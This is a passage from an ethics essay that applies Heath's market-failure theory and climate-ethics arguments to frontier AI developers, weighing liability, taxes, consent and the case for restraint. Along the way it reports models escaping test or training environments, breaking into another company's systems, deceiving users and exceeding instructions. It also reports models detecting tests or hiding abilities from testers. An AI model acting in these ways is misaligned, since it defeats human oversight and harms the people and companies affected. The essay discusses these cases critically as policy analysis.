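Some researchers think the catastrophic risk is too speculative to justify drastic restraint. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Both also contributed to the international safety report, so people can accept its findings without expecting catastrophe. AI has improved very quickly since they wrote the essay, but their argument depends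 more on how slowly institutions adopt new technology than on what the technology can do.

Forecasters have also given lower estimates than Amodei. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, people with good records on shorter-range questions, put it at about 0.4%. Both groups expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did. This is only weak evidence that they underestimated the risk too, because a technology can improve quickly without becoming deadly.

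Others accept that the risk is real but think it is worth taking. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in 2023 that a chance of extinction below 2% would not justify halting AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers.

If the risk is one in a billion, developers still impose it without paying for it, but the resulting duty is tiny. If the risk is substantial but the benefits outweigh it, the market failure remains, and developers still need to justify deciding for everyone else.

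### How much of the risk developers pay for

As of December 2026, members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but Congress has passed none. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

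The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules may well make AI safer. But a developer that follows them pays nothing for whatever risk is left, much as an oil company can meet every safety standard on its rigs and pay nothing for the carbon in its oil.

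Liability could make developers pay for the rest. Ramakrishnan explains that in the United States, the only kind that clearly applies to them is negligence, which makes a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Families have sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several such cases in January 2026. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will extend strict liability for defective products to software, so victims won't have to prove that the developer was careless.

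Courts can therefore put a price on many harms to individuals, but liability works worst for the largest harms. According to Lawfare, no AI company is likely to be able to pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or worse. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It pays only what it can, and the victims bear the remaining losses.

Ramakrishnan uses a numerical example to show why this matters for the choice of legal rule. Suppose a developer can release a model cautiously, with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or more profitably, with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. The developer has $500 billion in assets, and courts would regard only the cautious release as reasonable care.

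| | Cautious release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to the public | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected payment if liable regardless of fault | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected payment if liable only for negligence | nothing | $5 billion |

If the developer is liable regardless of fault, it pays the same whether or not it is careful, so it will choose the more profitable release. A negligence rule gives it a $5 billion reason to be careful, which is part of why Ramakrishnan prefers it. But under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the $10 billion of expected damage that remains, so all of that risk is unpriced.

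Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, and concludes that governments urgently need to regulate AI before harm occurs. Two of the federal proposals would change what developers pay. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product liability principles, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Neither would charge a developer more for releasing a model that is more likely to cause a catastrophe whose damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

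### The oil verdicts applied to AI

No business ethicist seems to have applied Heath's theory to frontier AI developers in print. The verdicts in the table are inferences from premises that philosophers developed for other industries.

| Verdict on oil companies | For AI developers | The premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law is not enough | Stronger | Whether legislators have had a fair chance to set the rules |
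| Heath: don't sell what would not sell at its full cost | Intact in principle, weaker in practice | How large the unpriced cost is |
| Heath: don't obstruct rules that correct the market failure | Intact, but breaches are harder to prove | Whether a proposed rule would really reduce the risk |
| Severe-harm constraint | Stronger if exposure to risk is a burden, otherwise much weaker | Whether a risk can burden people before any harm occurs |
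| Shue: don't inflict avoidable severe harm | Stronger on avoidability, weaker on harm | Whether people understand how the harm would happen |
| Grasso: repair the damage already done | Does not yet apply to catastrophe | Whether the damage has happened |

### A law that is still being written

Friedman left it to legislators to decide how much harm companies may do. Governments have negotiated over carbon for more than thirty years, so when one refuses to price it, it has made a decision, even if a bad one. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts the Paris Agreement and Australia's mandatory climate disclosures with how little the world has done about AI.

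AI also changes faster than legislatures can pass laws. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, quotes Microsoft as saying that AI development has outpaced governance frameworks. A company that believes this can hardly treat the lack of a rule as proof that the public approves of what it is doing.

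Friedman's worry about unelected executives making public policy also counts against AI developers. An executive who decides that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is acceptable is making public policy, and imposing the decision on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check such decisions before a model is released. Some companies count only the risk a model adds to that posed by existing models, so their standards can fall when their rivals' do.

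A defender of Friedman could reply that the law already covers harms from AI, because negligence applies to new technologies automatically. This is a better reply than oil companies have for their carbon emissions. But it works only for harms small enough for the company to pay for, and the dispute is about larger ones.

Heath's duty not to obstruct corrective rules also applies to AI, and it may matter more while the rules are still unwritten. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to weaken a tax on them, while the people it should help are scattered. But a company can more easily oppose an AI rule in good faith than a carbon tax. Almost any carbon tax reduces emissions, whereas a badly chosen safety test might slow careful developers without catching anything dangerous. To show that a company breached the duty, a critic would need evidence that the rule would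 have worked, or that the company offered no better one.

### Heath's argument with a risk in place of carbon

Heath's rule against exploiting market failures doesn't depend on the industry, so only the steps about carbon need to change:

1. An unpriced risk of AI catastrophe is a market failure.
2. A developer exploits this failure when it trains or releases a model that it would have held back if it had to pay for the risk.
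3. So a developer acts wrongly when it trains or releases such a model, even where the law allows it.

Premise 1 can hold even if the catastrophe never comes, because a risk can make people worse off before anything happens. Suppose a company stores explosives beside a town and buys no insurance. The residents are already worse off, since they would pay to have the explosives moved and their houses will sell for less. Economic theory treats risks the same way. In the version of the welfare theorem that covers uncertainty, people can trade claims on what happens in each possible future. A developer would then have to buy the public's acceptance of the risk, but no such market exists for AI catastrophe.

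The web essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* compares AI risk to pollution, with the added difficulty that people disagree about whether it is harmful at all and when its effects will appear. This disagreement makes premise 2 much harder to apply, though it doesn't refute premise 1. Without a price for the risk, a developer can't know which models it would hold back if it had to pay.

One way to price the risk of a catastrophe is to multiply its probability by the damage it would do. Häggström calculates that a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 people on average. The table extends this calculation to other probabilities, using a value of $1 million per life. This is low, since American regulators use more than $10 million.

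| Chance that a release kills everyone | Expected deaths | Price of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $8 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $80 trillion |

Suppose a new model would be worth $200 billion to its developer and customers together. Releasing it is then efficient only if the chance that it causes extinction is below one in 40,000. If the total risk from AI were 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, and were spread evenly over a hundred major releases, each release would have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The developer should then hold the model back, even if it were worth $2 trillion. With the superforecasters' 0.4%, the chance per release would be about one in 25,000, so the $200 billion model would narrowly fail the test and a $2 trillion model would easily pass.

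So under Heath's theory, the developers who believe their own warnings have the most to justify. A chief executive who sincerely puts the risk at 10% or more has to show that the benefits are enormous or that this particular model adds very little to the danger, while one who sincerely and reasonably thinks the risk is negligible may go ahead. This is uncomfortable because the theory permits more to optimists, and developers have a financial interest in being optimistic.

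Bennett would tell managers to look to democratic processes for guidance instead of choosing the number themselves. That helps more with deciding how cautious to be than with estimating the probability, which is a matter of fact. Independent experts could judge the probability with less of a stake in the answer than managers have.

Häggström is also wary of the calculation, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can produce absurd advice. Häggström thinks that if the risk is one in a million, the 8,000 expected deaths should weigh heavily in the decision but don't settle it. Outright prohibition is easier to defend when the probability isn't tiny, and Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages.

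### Whether a tax could set the price

If governments taxed the risk at the right rate, developers wouldn't have to guess. Faivre and Cen include catastrophe among the harms that an AI tax might address, because companies keep the gains from frontier development while society and future generations bear the risk. They add that the risk does some harm even if the catastrophe never comes, through fear and the measures people take in response. A tax meant to correct behaviour should roughly equal the harm done by one more unit of the activity, but Faivre and Cen describe the probabilities and expected harm of catastrophe as inherently speculative.

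One proposal is to tax unusually large profits, since the companies that build the largest models often earn the most from them. Such a tax would raise money, but it would not charge developers for each additional risk they take. If two developers made the same profit and one took ten times the risk, they would owe the same amount. Under Heath's theory, correcting the market failure requires a price that changes which models developers build, so a profits tax would leave the failure mostly in place.

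A tax on training could come closer. Faivre and Cen argue that when harm is hard to reverse and arises in production, it is better to tax an early stage than customers. Governments could charge for the computing power used to train large models. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and developers would restructure their work to stay just under any threshold. Governments could also tax models less if they do well on safety tests, but developers might then learn to pass the tests without making the models safer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, which may also distort the results.

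Even a badly measured tax could be useful, since governments could spend the revenue on inspectors and independent testing. American tax bills can also pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills in practice need more votes. But Faivre and Cen also worry that companies may treat a tax as a moral licence to carry on. This worry is more serious for AI than for carbon. On Heath's account, someone who has paid the full social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide has met their obligations. A developer that has paid a tax based on a guess has not clearly met its own, and if the guess is far too low, no later payment can repair the harm.

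### Harms that may never happen

Endörfer and Larue's severe-harm constraint concerns foreseeable and unjustifiable burdens on third parties, and it doesn't require a price. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, they object to negative externalities because they make third parties worse off without compensation or consent. The burden from AI is foreseeable, since developers clearly know about the danger, and it could be death, the most severe burden.

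Endörfer and Larue don't discuss risk, so their constraint leaves open whether anyone bears a burden if the catastrophe never happens. The narrow reading, on which only actual harm counts, seems mistaken because it implies that a developer does nothing wrong if its dangerous release happens to cause no harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrians they endangered. The narrow reading would also make the constraint useless as guidance, since developers have to decide before anybody knows the outcome.

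If exposure to a risk counts as a burden, the constraint is stricter for AI than for oil. A single oil field warms the planet by millionths of a degree, so its share of the damage is hard to call severe, whereas a single AI release could, on some views, cause an entire catastrophe. But everything people do carries some risk, so the constraint needs a threshold above which a risk becomes unjustifiable, and Endörfer and Larue's sketch doesn't include one. The threshold would surely depend partly on how much the people at risk benefit.

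The same question arises for Shue's principle that it is wrong to inflict severe, avoidable harm, but Shue wrote about risk in a separate 2010 essay on climate change. He argued that people should act without waiting for precise probabilities when three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive, people must understand how it would come about and see the conditions for it building up, and the cost of preventing it must not be excessive.

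AI could plainly cause a massive loss. Whether the condition about understanding is met depends on the catastrophe. People understand fairly well how a terrorist could use expert help to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. How AI systems might escape human control is much more disputed. Under Shue's argument, developers therefore have a firmer duty to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control, even though loss of control could do more damage.

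The cost condition is easier to meet for AI than for oil in one way. A hospital with a diesel generator can't do without fuel this year, but an AI developer could delay its next model and go on selling the current one without cutting anybody off from something they rely on now. People would still have to wait for the new model's benefits, and that loss could be large if the model would have helped to find new medicines.

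Shue also allows companies to keep selling a product if they make it safe. AI developers can say they are trying to make their products safe, but they can't easily show that they have succeeded.

Grasso's duty of reparation applies much less to AI developers than to oil companies. Developers may owe compensation for harm their products have already done, but they can't repair a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to compensate. Almost all of their duties about catastrophe are therefore duties to prevent it.

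### Risking everyone's lives without asking

Häggström goes further than any of these inferences and argues that what the leading developers are doing is morally impermissible. The argument opens with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the passengers, a family, whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, since jumping would save only five minutes and have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025, because nobody could reliably estimate the risk, billions of lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman had asked few or none of those people for permission.

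The comparison makes the question look easier than it is. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death means losing about 146 days of life on average. It would be absurd to give up that much to save five minutes, but not for a cure for cancer. Häggström accepts that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but this difference counts in the developer's favour. The larger number of lives at stake doesn't cancel it out, because more people might benefit too.

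The argument about evidence is stronger. Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly that a model is safe before they release it, and that their tests can't show this. Testers can't try every situation the model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities during the test. People inside the company also have to use the model before release to test it, and a model good at manipulation could manipulate them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report said the model was probably not yet able to replicate and gather resources on its own, and called for more research.

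No catastrophe has followed from GPT-4 or GPT-5, but that shows little about a small risk, since a release with a 1% chance of disaster would turn out fine 99 times in 100. Demanding convincing proof of safety could also block almost any new technology, so the demand needs to depend on how bad the worst case is. It seems reasonable for a product that its maker has linked to human extinction, but excessive for a new spreadsheet program.

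Häggström also shows why the acceptable risk for one model can't be as high as the acceptable risk for AI as a whole. If every major release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them, even though each developer had stayed within a 2% limit. Norway's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem when it required the state to consider the emissions from approved oil projects together.

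Permission is harder to require of AI developers than of doctors. A doctor must get the patient's informed consent, but if every person on Earth could veto a risky project, almost no large project could go ahead. Anything less than a veto leaves some people exposed to a risk they refused. Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard, and calls instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

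That still leaves out people in countries that don't hold free elections or don't host a frontier developer. But the demand is more realistic for AI than a similar one would be for oil. An oil company can't ask a farmer of 2060 who may not be born yet, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe in the next few years would kill are alive now, and many can vote. Häggström cites polls that suggest a majority in Western countries already wants to slow the race to superintelligence, although polls don't usually require people to say what they would give up.

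## How catastrophic AI risk differs from carbon emissions

Unlike oil companies, AI developers could seek the consent of most of the people they put at risk, and going ahead without it counts against them. Some other differences count in their favour.

### Damage that adds up and a disputed probability

Each barrel of oil adds a little to total carbon emissions, which scientists can measure, and the warming remains after the company has closed. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no lasting effect if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so AI developers owe less for the past than oil companies do.

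AI developers are in a worse position than oil companies to decide what to do next. On the most plausible reading, Heath tells a firm to act as if governments had priced the harm properly. The main estimates of carbon damage differ by a factor of about 15, but an oil company can still use them. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction and the top of Amodei's range, 25%, differ by a factor of more than 60. More data can narrow the carbon estimates, but there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the AI risk.

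Häggström compares AI developers to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded that ignition was very unlikely but that further work was highly desirable, and the test went ahead in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know it then. The physicists had equations that could eventually settle the question, but nobody has equations for predicting what a model cleverer than its makers will do.

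The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that capping an activity can be safer than charging for it when damage rises steeply beyond some point and the cost of avoiding that damage is uncertain. He later argued that even a small chance of ruinous climate change justifies strong policy. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, applies this reasoning to AI, which it calls "climate change on steroids".

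Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on how capable their systems may become relative to people, and would pass each threshold only after showing that they had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Another problem is that perplexity measures ability, and two equally able models could differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

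A limit would spare developers from guessing a price, but somebody would still have to judge how much evidence of safety is enough. Without an agreed number, the developer can't easily show that a particular release was right. This seems more serious than the critics' difficulty in proving it wrong, because the developer is the one who wants to go ahead.

### Losses that nobody could pay for

Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected harm is eight million deaths, or $8 trillion at the low value of $1 million a life. A developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is one eight-thousandth of the expected harm. In practice its expected liability is zero, because nobody would be alive to sue.

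The table shows what happens with smaller disasters, keeping the probability at 0.1%.

| Deaths if the release goes wrong | Expected damage | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 8 billion | $8 trillion | $1 billion at most, in practice nothing |

A developer's liability stops rising once the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a developer could halve the risk of extinction by spending $2 billion on safeguards. The public would gain $4 trillion, but the developer would lose money because its expected liability would fall by at most $500 million.

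Oil companies couldn't pay for all their damage either. Callahan and Mankin trace economic losses from extreme heat to Chevron that far exceed the company's value. But those losses built up over decades, and governments could have collected a carbon price on each barrel during that time. An AI developer might do all of its damage at once, before anyone had collected any payment for the risk.

No developer could compensate its victims after an extinction, which makes the developer's position worse on any view that allows a company to impose a loss as long as it pays the victims. Feinberg's hiker can later pay the cabin's owner for the furniture he burned, and Mintz-Woo and Leroux accept emissions on the condition that the victims are paid.

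### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil is a law professor who works mainly on climate change. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the same difficulty, that most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil wants courts to collect money from developers before such a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's own loss. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would also charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked. Weil explains the idea at length in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

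Suppose a release has a one in 100 million chance of causing extinction, or $80 million of expected damage, and a 1% chance of causing a near miss. If the court charged $8 billion for a near miss, the developer would expect to pay 1% of that, or $80 million. The developer would then bear the full expected cost of the extinction risk, in damages that could be collected because people had survived.

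The proposal can't fully price larger risks. If the chance of extinction were 0.1%, the award for a near miss would have to be $800 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt before paying it. The developer would expect to pay at most $10 billion, ten times as much as without the proposal but only 1/800 of the expected harm. Even if a near miss were certain, it could pay no more than $1 trillion. So damages alone can't fully price a release by such a company if the chance of extinction is more than one in 8,000.

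Weil would combine punitive damages with other measures, including strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance would let courts collect more than the developer owns and give the insurer a reason to inspect the model, though no insurer could cover the largest awards. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil defends strict liability by analogy with people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who already have to pay for any injuries that result, however careful they were.

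Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law can only partly govern AI and should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core problem of frontier AI, because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others. This is an advantage when the developer can pay for the harm, but when it can't, a regulator's power to forbid the release is a stronger tool.

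Courts would also have to estimate the probability of extinction. A jury that accepted Amodei's estimate would bankrupt the company, while one that accepted a sceptic's would add almost nothing to the award. Weil's proposal therefore leaves the probability unsettled, but it has the estimate chosen by people with no shares in the company instead of by its board.

Another objection, from the online discussion of Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, is that developers might focus on eliminating warning shots and do little about the catastrophe itself. For example, a developer might train its models to avoid small, visible accidents without fixing the underlying fault. Weil agrees that this could happen. His answer is to make the award depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the uninsurable risk, so that developers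 pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is right in principle, but it gives the court a second number to guess. And if a catastrophe came without any near miss, the developer would never have paid anything.

### Danger before the first sale

More than four fifths of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning it, so an oil company can say that its customers do most of the damage. An AI developer can say something similar about misuse. A terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help is clearly to blame, even if the developer is too.

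The defence fails when the danger arises in training or testing, because there are no customers yet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stressed that OpenAI's employees had made the safety decisions at every step.

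OpenAI's own rules address risks that arise before a model is released. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models in the most dangerous category, whether or not the company plans to release them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own precautions.

An AI developer's position is worse than an oil company's because it has nobody to share the responsibility with. Heath's duty also has to begin earlier for the developer, before it trains a model. An oil company can meet the duty by leaving some barrels unsold, but a developer that trains a dangerous model has already exposed the public to a risk, even if it never sells the model.

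An AI developer can reduce catastrophic risk without asking its customers to change their behavior. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is expensive, but it acts directly on the danger. An oil company that spent a fifth more on running its rigs would not reduce its customers' emissions.

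### Being safer than the replacement

One barrel of oil is much like another, so if rivals completely replace the oil a company withholds, its restraint achieves nothing but usually does no harm. AI developers can make the bolder claim that if they held back, someone more reckless would take their place and put the world in more danger.

Häggström lists this belief among the likely reasons why developers press on, and cites the history of the industry. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. The developers' argument is closer than any an oil company can make to Williams's case of the chemist, whose replacement would have been keener to work on the weapons.

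Whether taking part lowers the total risk depends on how many rival models the developer keeps off the market. Let *p* be the risk from one of its own models, *q* the risk from a rival's model, and *k* the number of rival models that each of its own displaces. Let *a* be the extra risk it causes by making rivals hurry, and *b* the risk it removes in other ways, such as by publishing safety research that rivals use. Taking part reduces the total risk only if:

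*p* + *a* < *k* × *q* + *b*

Suppose each of the developer's models carries a 0.1% risk and each of its rivals' models carries a 0.2% risk, ignoring *a* and *b* for now.

| Rival models displaced by each of its own | Rival risk avoided | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.10 points lower |
| 0.6 | 0.12% | 0.02 points lower |
| 0.5 | 0.10% | none |
| 0.3 | 0.06% | 0.04 points higher |

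So a developer that is twice as safe has to displace at least one rival model for every two it builds. For the argument to justify taking part, the following would all have to be true:

1. The developer really is safer than its rivals.
2. Its models largely take the place of theirs instead of adding to them.
3. It doesn't add more danger by hurrying its rivals than it removes by being safer and by influencing them.
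4. It would stop if any of this ceased to be true.

A developer can easily believe that it meets the first condition. Each can think the others are more dangerous, but they can't all be right. In August 2026, for example, Altman warned about a few powerful companies controlling AI, which TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* took as a reference to Amodei. People judge their own safety poorly when their fortunes and careers depend on the answer, so tests by outsiders would be much better evidence than a developer's own opinion.

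The industry's history also casts doubt on the second condition. DeepMind didn't stop when OpenAI was founded, and neither did OpenAI when Anthropic was founded. The newcomers may have raised safety standards, which would count under *b*, but the most obvious result of this distrust is that more companies are now building the technology. On the third condition, Häggström compares combining market pressure with "someone else will do it" to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

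Even a developer that met all four conditions would be justified only in taking part, not in going as fast as possible. It could justify only the risks it needed to take to stay competitive enough to displace its rivals.

Because there are few frontier AI developers, the effect of holding back also depends on which developer does it. When an oil producer withholds a barrel, world consumption falls by about the same fraction of a barrel whether the producer is small or large. If the leading AI developer is six months ahead and shelves a model, the world may get that capability six months later. If the fourth-place developer shelves a model, it doesn't delay the most advanced capabilities, although there is one fewer place where an accident could happen. The leader therefore has the weakest grounds for claiming that its restraint is pointless.

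A handful of AI companies can also monitor one another and bargain more easily than the world's oil producers can. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement might be difficult. Competition law could hinder such coordination, as it does for oil companies.

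### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. It should have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

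OpenAI had strong rivals and still gave up a release it had planned for the following month, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. The decision also showed outsiders that a developer's safety tests can change what it sells, whereas they rarely learn when an internal carbon price has stopped an oil project.

The decision is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back for the sake of people who aren't its customers. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and an oil company would also stop selling petrol if it found water in it. A better test of Heath's duty would be a model that customers love but that puts strangers at risk. OpenAI may well have been thinking of strangers, as Jain said the company wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model. But the decision would have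 made commercial sense even if it wasn't.

OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence, because no customer had a faulty product to complain about. In August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It held its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin). But these pauses followed security failures, which give a company legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while.

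The shelving also had only a brief effect. OpenAI published a safety report for a sibling model, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving. A short delay can still be worthwhile, because a developer can use the time to correct a fault, whereas oil left underground doesn't get any cleaner. The October report includes tests of whether the model deceives users. BP kept its promise to produce less oil only until breaking it became much more profitable, and nobody has seen how OpenAI would behave if it couldn't correct a fault for two years while a rival pulled ahead.

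### Shared danger and shared benefits

An extinction caused by AI would kill the developer's owners, staff and customers along with everyone else. This should give them a reason for care that oil companies lack, since an oil executive can move somewhere cool and well defended against floods.

AI developers would share in a catastrophe they caused, but this gives them less reason for caution than it seems to. For somebody with forty years left to live, a 0.1% chance of death shortens life by about 15 days on average. An executive who stood to become very rich might accept that for purely selfish reasons. And if 5,000 people work for the developer, they make up less than one in a million of the people at risk, so staff who consider only their own lives leave out almost all of the harm, however much they value those lives. Sharing a danger suggests that somebody sincerely thinks it acceptable,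 but it doesn't entitle them to impose it on others, just as a parent who drives too fast with their own children in the car still endangers other drivers.

An AI developer can appeal to the benefits of its product more easily than an oil company can, because the same people might bear AI's risks and receive its benefits. An oil company can't use the commuter's gain to offset the farmer's loss. If each person expected to gain more from AI than they risked, they would all have a reason to accept the risk, and this is the kind of mutually beneficial exchange that Heath's theory is built on.

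At $1 million a life, the release with a 0.1% chance of extinction exposes each person to a risk worth $1,000. The developer would have to provide everyone on Earth with benefits worth that much in advance, since nobody can receive compensation after extinction. At the $10 million a life that American regulators use, the figure is $10,000 each.

The essay in Resources suggests that the US government could spread the gains from AI by taxing the text that AI models process, or by changing how it taxes capital gains. Some of the money would go into a permanent fund like those that Alaska and Norway built from oil. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for such a fund, and OpenAI promises in *Built for broad benefit* to distribute the benefits of AI as widely as possible. But an American fund would presumably pay only Americans, even though a catastrophe would also kill people in other countries,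 such as Kenya. Most major AI companies also aren't yet profitable, so for now people are bearing the risk for gains they have only been promised.

The benefits needn't be money. New medicines could be worth far more than $1,000 to most people, and wouldn't depend on a fund. But they justify hurrying only if people couldn't get them a little later at less risk. Suppose that waiting a year would halve the 0.1% risk, saving four million expected lives. Around 60 million people die each year. If the new model would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, so waiting is clearly better. Hurrying would be worthwhile only if the model prevented at least about 7% of the world's deaths that year. Someone who thinks a year's delay would barely reduce the risk will get a different answer, and thoughtful supporters and opponents of rapid development probably disagree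 most about how much delay would reduce it.

### Candour and denial

AI companies have often announced that their products might end civilisation. Even the nuclear industry never did that, according to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril writes that executives of several American cigarette companies did the reverse in December 1953, when they met to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research, and that other industries later copied them. Exxon's chief executive took much the same line when he dismissed climate models in 1999.

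Kayser-Bril regards the warnings of extinction as a strategy that drew attention away from discrimination and deepfakes while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and made the developers look like the only people who could control their creations. Elon Musk and several other executives publicly urged a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them paused. That is good evidence that they wouldn't stop on their own, but weaker evidence of bad faith, because a person can sincerely want everybody to stop and still be unwilling to stop alone.

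Candour from AI developers, whatever its motive, is more useful to the potential victims than candour from oil companies would have been to theirs. More honesty from Exxon in the 1980s could have helped people born in 2050 only if others had acted for them. Most of the people at risk from AI can hear the warning themselves and press their governments to respond. A candid developer therefore avoids the wrong of misleading the public and gives people some chance to protect themselves, but it still exposes them to the danger.

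AI leaders who talk so often about the risk must know of it, as Häggström rightly argues, so they also can't plead ignorance. Criminal law usually treats someone who sees a danger and goes ahead without good reason as worse than someone who carelessly fails to notice it. Developers who believe their own warnings and can't justify the risk are in the first group.

A company that knows about a risk and hides it is just as reckless as one that admits it, and it also deceives people. Blaming developers for risks they knowingly take therefore doesn't punish honesty, because a silent company that pleaded ignorance would be lying. If a candid developer and a silent one knew the same things and otherwise acted the same way, the candid one is less to blame, though it is still more to blame than a developer that could not have known.

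Candour also deserves more credit when it is specific. Exxon's scientists projected warming in fractions of a degree per decade, and legislators could have acted on those figures if the company had published and defended them. A statement that AI could kill everybody gives legislators much less to act on than a report on what one model did in testing. According to the essay in Resources, AI companies have for years urged the federal government to step in. As with Exxon's support for a carbon tax, the test of their sincerity is what they do when a bill looks likely to pass.
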